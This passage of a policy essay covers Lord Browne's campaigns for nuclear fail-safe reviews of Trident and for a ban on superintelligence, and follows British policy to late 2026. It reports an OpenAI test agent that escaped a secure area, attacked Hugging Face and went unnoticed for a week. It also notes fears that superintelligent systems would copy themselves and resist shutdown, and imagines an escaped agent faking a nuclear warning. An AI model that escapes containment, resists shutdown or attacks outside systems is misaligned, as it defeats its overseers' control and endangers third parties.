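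Her promise answered only part of Reid's question. A prime minister could keep sole authority over the weapons and still make a terrible decision because software had misread the evidence. Petrov doubted the computer's warning, which takes time and some independent way of judging. Britain had joined the United States and France in a similar commitment to human control in August 2022, but the nuclear states have no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Isabelle Williams argues in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, that human control may mean little if leaders depend on assessments by AI or have to rely on it to keep up. She wants fail-safe reviews to trace where AI enters the process.

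Other peers pressed Goldie on what Britain would learn from the Americans, and she said Britain was always willing to look at what other nations did. Lord Coaker, for Labour, supported the deterrent but asked how far Britain was involved in the American review. He quoted what he took to be the US government's view that the review offered "an historic opportunity" to reduce nuclear risk. The words match the fact sheet from NTI, Browne's own organisation, so Goldie was hearing its case from Coaker as well as Browne.

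### What British officials said in 2024

The fullest account of the government's reasons comes from talks in London on 30 October 2024, when a delegation from the ELN and NTI met British officials and experts. Labour had taken office in July and Coaker had become a defence minister, but the officials still opposed an American-style independent review. According to NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), they said that an in-house body already reviewed Britain's safeguards continuously and that the United States also reviewed them every year under a 1958 defence agreement. They argued that America had many kinds of nuclear weapon and no regular review of them all, whereas Britain had only one system, and that an additional review might be redundant.

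The in-house body is the Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group. Rear Admiral John Gower, who was responsible for it from late 2008 to late 2014, wrote on BASIC's website in 2016 that it produced an annual report on the vulnerability of the entire deterrent, including its infrastructure and operations. This sounds much like the end-to-end assessment that Browne demanded in 2015, and the ministry had apparently been doing it for years.

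Gower was also confident that the group identified "every element of vulnerability, actual or potential". No one can know that about a complex system. The group may have been as skilled as Gower thought, but its members cannot report a weakness they have failed to imagine. American officials showed similar confidence in weapons that the Pentagon's testers found easy to break into.

The annual American review is a better answer, because the reviewers do not work for the Ministry of Defence. But the two navies use the same American-built missile, so their experts may miss some of the same problems. The American reviewers may also have little to say about matters specific to Britain, such as the prime minister's sealed letters.

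The claim that Britain has only one system also weakened in June 2025, when the government announced that it would buy F-35A aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs. Berghofer sees this return to air-launched weapons as a reason for ministers to explain their safeguards more fully, especially since they plan a public campaign to build support for the deterrent.

The officials had the stronger case on how often to look for weaknesses, because a permanent group should catch a new flaw much sooner than a committee that meets once in thirty years. But they admitted that independent outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers" and provide additional assurance. An outside review every decade or so, by people with security clearance, would add to the permanent group's work without replacing it. It would cost little compared with the submarines, and the American locks suggest that it might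 produce something useful.

Secrecy was the weakest part of the British position. In 2024 ministers could not discuss the review arrangements even with Parliament, although Gower had described them in public eight years earlier. Britain had also published a report on the safety of its nuclear weapons in 1992. France sets out in its defence code who is responsible for controlling its weapons, keeps those who secure the system separate from those who would carry out an order, and reports to parliament. Ministers could likewise tell Parliament who reviews Trident, how often, and whether the reviews cover cyberattack and AI, without helping an attacker much.

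The officials were cautiously interested in being more open. NTI concluded that Britain appeared to have "a very good story to tell" about the scope and regularity of its reviews. That conclusion was generous, because the officials could not confirm in an unclassified meeting what the reviews covered. In October 2025 Berghofer wrote that Parliament had not publicly discussed the subject again since Browne's question. She proposed that Britain publish information about the in-house group and submit a paper on its safeguards to the 2026 NPT conference.

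### Whether other states would follow

Browne also made a diplomatic case in the Lords. He called a review a "concrete and transparent" way to reduce risk, and hoped that allies would follow the American example. The EASLG had first called for such reviews in June 2021, and repeated the call at the Munich Security Conference in February 2023, a few weeks before Browne's question. Browne led the 2023 statement with Nunn, Moniz, Ischinger and Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister who took part even though the full-scale war in Ukraine was a year old. Another 34 people from 12 countries signed it, according to NTI's *Advancing Global Nuclear "Fail-Safe"*.

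The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Advancing Global Nuclear "Fail-Safe"* (2023) urged each nuclear state to examine its own systems first. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) could then share results. The group hoped this would lead to joint measures, including more decision time and an understanding not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command or warning systems.

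*Three essential steps for reversing the slide to nuclear war* (2025), by the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, puts fail-safe reviews second, between keeping the moratorium on nuclear tests and preventing war in space. The group argued that the great attraction of a review was that it needs no negotiation, treaty or verification, and that each state can decide whether to share anything. But this makes it harder for a review to reassure other states, because a rival that sees no results has only the government's word that the review was thorough. British ministers currently offer only that assurance.

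Through its own project, the ELN set out in 2024 to win support in London, Paris, Moscow and NATO. It has since worked with NTI and a partner network in Asia to produce agreed summaries of workshops in Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan, but it lists none for Russia. The term "fail-safe" has been a minor obstacle. It is hard to translate into Russian or Chinese, and French officials tend to avoid it because they regard their own system as unique.

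There is little sign so far that one country's review leads others to hold their own. More than thirty years after the first comprehensive fail-safe review, Berghofer knows of no nuclear state except the United States that has carried one out. This is a poor test of Browne's idea, because the United States kept most of its first review secret and has published even less about its second. France's openness about its rules is a slightly better test, and it has not obviously prompted Russia or China to do the same. Berghofer says it is not certain that they would reciprocate.

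By February 2026 the campaigners were asking for less. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) called on nuclear states to strengthen their safeguards, which "could include" reviews. Browne was again a co-convener, but Ivanov did not sign. The statement gained support in Asia, including from a former head of Pakistan's army and a former commander of India's nuclear forces. The two countries fought a short conflict in May 2025, and each country's missiles could reach the other within minutes, leaving very little time to correct a false warning.

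The statement also asked the five recognised nuclear powers to consider a joint declaration supporting fail-safe measures around the time of the NPT conference that began in April. As chair of the five states' talks, Britain was well placed to promote this, but Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted new risk-reduction measures, according to the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. The conference ended without agreement on a final document, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had already expired in February, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports. With so little prospect of agreement, Britain's best reason for an outside review is that it might find a fault in Trident, which would be worth fixing even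 if no other country held a review.

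## Artificial intelligence in weapons and the call to ban superintelligence

In July 2023, four months after asking ministers for a fail-safe review, Browne called AI "a potentially existential risk" in the Lords' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*. At that stage he wanted regulation rather than a ban. He argued that companies expecting rules plan and invest with more confidence if a government signals early what the rules will be. The prime minister had just said he wanted Britain to help lead the world in regulating AI. Browne asked how the prime minister could shape international law while Britain's own was "still largely hypothetical".

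Browne also asked how ministers would find out what the British public would tolerate in AI-enabled weapons. The government had promised to limit the weapons to what the public would accept, but it had never consulted the public on its defence AI strategy. He admitted that tolerance is very hard to measure when people know little about the subject. He was then a member of a Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, chaired by Lord Lisvane.

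### AI in nuclear command and control

The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, published in December 2023, urged the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), members feared that someone might hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and that people might mistake statistical correlations in its output for fact. They also thought AI would leave less time to make decisions in a crisis.

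A state that banned all AI from its nuclear systems would lose the technology's defensive uses, while an enemy could still use AI against those systems. Lisvane told the Lords in April 2024 that AI could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence and protect NC3 against cyberattack (Hansard, 2024). Evidence to the committee, published by UK Parliament, raised the possibility that attackers could use AI to hack early warning systems or feed them deepfakes. A narrower ban, on using AI to judge whether an attack is real or to recommend a response, would address most of the committee's fears while still allowing the defensive uses.

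The government neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) repeats ministers' 2023 promise of human political control over nuclear weapons and says Britain was encouraging other nuclear states to make the same promise. Lisvane concluded that ministers "do not commit to removing AI entirely". In February 2025 Lord Coaker, by then a defence minister, was asked in writing who was working on AI in NC3 and whether anyone had studied the risks. According to Hansard, he replied that only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons and that ministers do not discuss the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Britain's nuclear command system uses any AI.

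### Weapons the ministry would not define

In his April 2024 speech in the *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, Browne took up another of the committee's complaints, that the ministry had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. He asked how Britain could help to regulate such weapons if it could not find "even provisional words" for them. He compared this to making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret and "whose very existence is merely a rumour". He accepted that any definition would have to change with the technology. He also cited committee witnesses Stuart Russell, who had said that vagueness was harming cooperation between governments, and Professor Taddeo, who had warned that unscrupulous states could build these weapons without calling them autonomous.

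The ministry had first told the committee that a narrow definition might soon become outdated. By February 2024 it was more candid, saying that people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, and that this threatened British interests when Russia was at war in Ukraine. The committee wanted to call a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further human intervention. The ministry also objected that this definition could include systems whose operators never let them act alone. Minto (2024), the defence minister who replied to the debate, added that states which ignore the law could use a definition to constrain those that obey it.

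The worry about wording has some basis. The Phalanx gun on Royal Navy ships can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, and hardly anyone wants to ban it. Lord Hamilton, another committee member, recalled that even the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had said its objections did not apply to Phalanx. But Browne had the better of this argument, because such cases are a reason to write a careful definition rather than go without one. Minto also assured the Lords that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but nobody can check that assurance until the ministry defines the term. Britain had also agreed in United Nations talks that governments should draft elements of a possible agreement on these weapons by 2025.

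### From an instrument to an agent

By June 2026 Browne wanted superintelligence banned. In his article for RUSI, he wrote that he had spent much of his career believing nuclear war was the gravest danger to humanity, and now thought superintelligence was a threat on a similar scale.

Browne's main argument is that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, while a superintelligent system would be an agent. He expects such a system to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, none of which a warhead can do. Whoever built one, he argues, would be handing control of a weapon "to the weapon itself". He adds that the world has only narrowly avoided nuclear disaster even with people in command.

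If he is right about what such systems could do, the distinction matters because the existing safeguards against nuclear war all work on people. Deterrence frightens leaders, coded locks stop crews and treaties bind governments. None of these would obviously restrain a machine with its own goals. Some evidence already suggests that far weaker systems can escape their makers' control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI noticed (Ahmed 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Hugging Face contained it, but nobody knows whether people could contain a much more capable system.

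Browne recalls that before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 1945, some of the scientists feared that it might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne writes that leading AI scientists are telling governments "the opposite": that they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people.

The two cases are not quite opposites, because the Trinity scientists had a theory that let them calculate the danger and AI scientists have no comparable theory. AI scientists have therefore not calculated a high risk, but they warn that nobody can show the risk to be low. That is still a good reason to hold back, since the Trinity scientists would not have been justified in going ahead without their calculation. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), were more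 careful than Browne in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, writing that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Browne wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil, and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He thinks Britain is well placed to lead because it held the first AI safety summit, in 2023, and set up the institute before any other country had one. But the institute can test companies' models only if the companies agree. The ban need not be permanent. In 2025 Browne joined the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 others in calling for a prohibition until the public consents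 and scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. He also advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban.

The first step would achieve little by itself. Luciana Berger, a peer who campaigns with ControlAI, told Ahmed that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent could move the work abroad. A British ban would matter mainly as an example, and Browne's fail-safe campaign has shown that other nuclear states seldom follow examples.

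### The Lords debate of January 2026

Peers had already debated a moratorium, on 29 January 2026, but Browne did not speak. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked the government to seek an international moratorium. He pointed out that states had agreed nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in difficult times, according to Hansard (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which he said every country had signed within two years, although it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it.

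Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on whether the law should compel companies to open their models for safety testing.

Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, argued that enforcement would fail. He said that building a nuclear bomb requires uranium enrichment and huge facilities that other countries can see, yet North Korea still built one. He thought superintelligence would require far less and be much easier to hide. He also thought that whoever developed it first would probably win everything, so he worried more about a one-sided halt than about the technology. He wanted heavy spending on safety research and an offer to share a reliable kill switch with the world if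 anyone could invent one.

Markham's fear of falling behind applies much more to the United States than to Britain. Britain does not have the lead, so a British ban would not give it to North Korea.

Baroness Neville-Jones, also a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump's administration would not regulate AI and would probably obstruct others. In the meantime she wanted Britain to require researchers to tell the government what they were working on, and companies to report and audit their use of AI. This was the most practical suggestion in the debate, because Britain could do it alone and any later ban would need the same information.

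The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium. She preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing bodies such as the data protection and financial regulators, and said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Her approach suits a medical device or a lending program, but not the danger Browne describes, which could arise before anyone uses a system. Six months later, OpenAI's agent escaped while the company was still testing it. Clement-Jones had argued that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator.

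### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Inspectors can check nuclear agreements because they have physical things to measure. They can weigh uranium, count missiles and detect an underground test from the other side of the world. Markham was right to the extent that an agreement on AI would be harder to check, because a trained model is a file that someone can copy in secret, and the computers that train a forbidden system can also do lawful work.

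He went too far in suggesting that al-Qaeda might develop superintelligence unnoticed, because training the most capable models takes large data centres, a great deal of electricity and advanced chips that only a few companies make. A treaty could start with the chips and data centres, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into factories that also make ordinary products. But better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, so a limit on computing that worked at first would need frequent tightening. In the debate, Baroness Foster called for "verifiable commitments" from all the main AI-developing nations, but no speaker explained how to verify them.

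The ban's scope would also be hard to define, because an inspector could not apply Browne's definition of superintelligence to a half-trained model. A workable ban would have to set an earlier limit, perhaps on computing power or on letting AI systems design their successors, and it would also stop some useful research. Browne told the ministry in 2024 that a provisional definition was better than none, and his own proposal needs one too.

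Browne hopes that states would comply with a ban because none of them gains from a technology that nobody can control. This reasoning applies only to governments that agree superintelligence can't be controlled. A government that expects to control it will see it as an extremely valuable tool. Agreement therefore depends on persuading the American and Chinese governments that they could not control it, and better inspections would not do that.

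### British policy in late 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave his AI minister a seat at cabinet. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That month the AI minister told a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration (Narayan, 2026).

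Burnham sounded more like Browne by the end of the year. On 30 November he told MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a compact that includes independent verification of AI development.

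His government would take Browne's two steps in the opposite order. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it puts international agreement ahead of any dedicated law at home. *UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that no one country could pass an AI law, and that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. That is a serious objection to strict conditions on American companies selling in Britain, but a much weaker one to a ban on developing superintelligence in Britain, which need not affect imports.

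Ministers could also do a good deal short of a ban. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to inspect models, verify companies' safety claims independently and stop dangerous work. Filling some of these gaps would give Burnham something to show other governments. Browne's 2023 question about leading the world without rules at home still has no good answer.

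The international route is also difficult. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump told a United Nations meeting he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the same meeting. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China.

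### AI and the cyber danger of 2015

AI supports Browne's 2015 warning about Trident better than the faster chips he cited, because it gives attackers skill directly. Anthropic said in 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some "in every major operating system and web browser" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat*, 2026). The Defense Science Board had put the ability to discover unknown flaws in its middle tiers of attackers, but less skilled groups can now buy some of that ability.

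Mythos has also found flaws in classified American systems, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press in June 2026 that the model found them within hours, during tests that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them as quickly. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and attributing this to the head of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment. The official's account is safer to rely on because Warner was repeating what someone else had told him.

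Neither account mentions nuclear systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stresses that the test was an authorised exercise, not a break-in from outside. The test is therefore not evidence that a hacker could reach such networks, but it does show that highly protected systems can contain flaws their owners have missed. Officials who are sure that nuclear systems have no such flaws should want to run the same test on them.

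AI would probably help an intruder target Trident most through the networks of the companies that build the submarines and write their software. Attacks on ordinary targets are already increasing, and Burnham said that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. AI agents may also become attackers themselves. NTI's false-warning scenario required someone who could fake an attack and did not fear the war that might follow. An AI agent that had escaped its makers' control might fit that description better than any state or terrorist group, though no known agent has come close to doing anything of the kind.

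Defenders can use the same tools, and the owners of a system can search it for flaws without breaking in. But the best tools are American, which makes relying on them risky for Britain. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models, and the company responded by switching both models off for every customer. If Britain came to depend on such a model to check Trident's software, a US government order could suddenly stop the checks.
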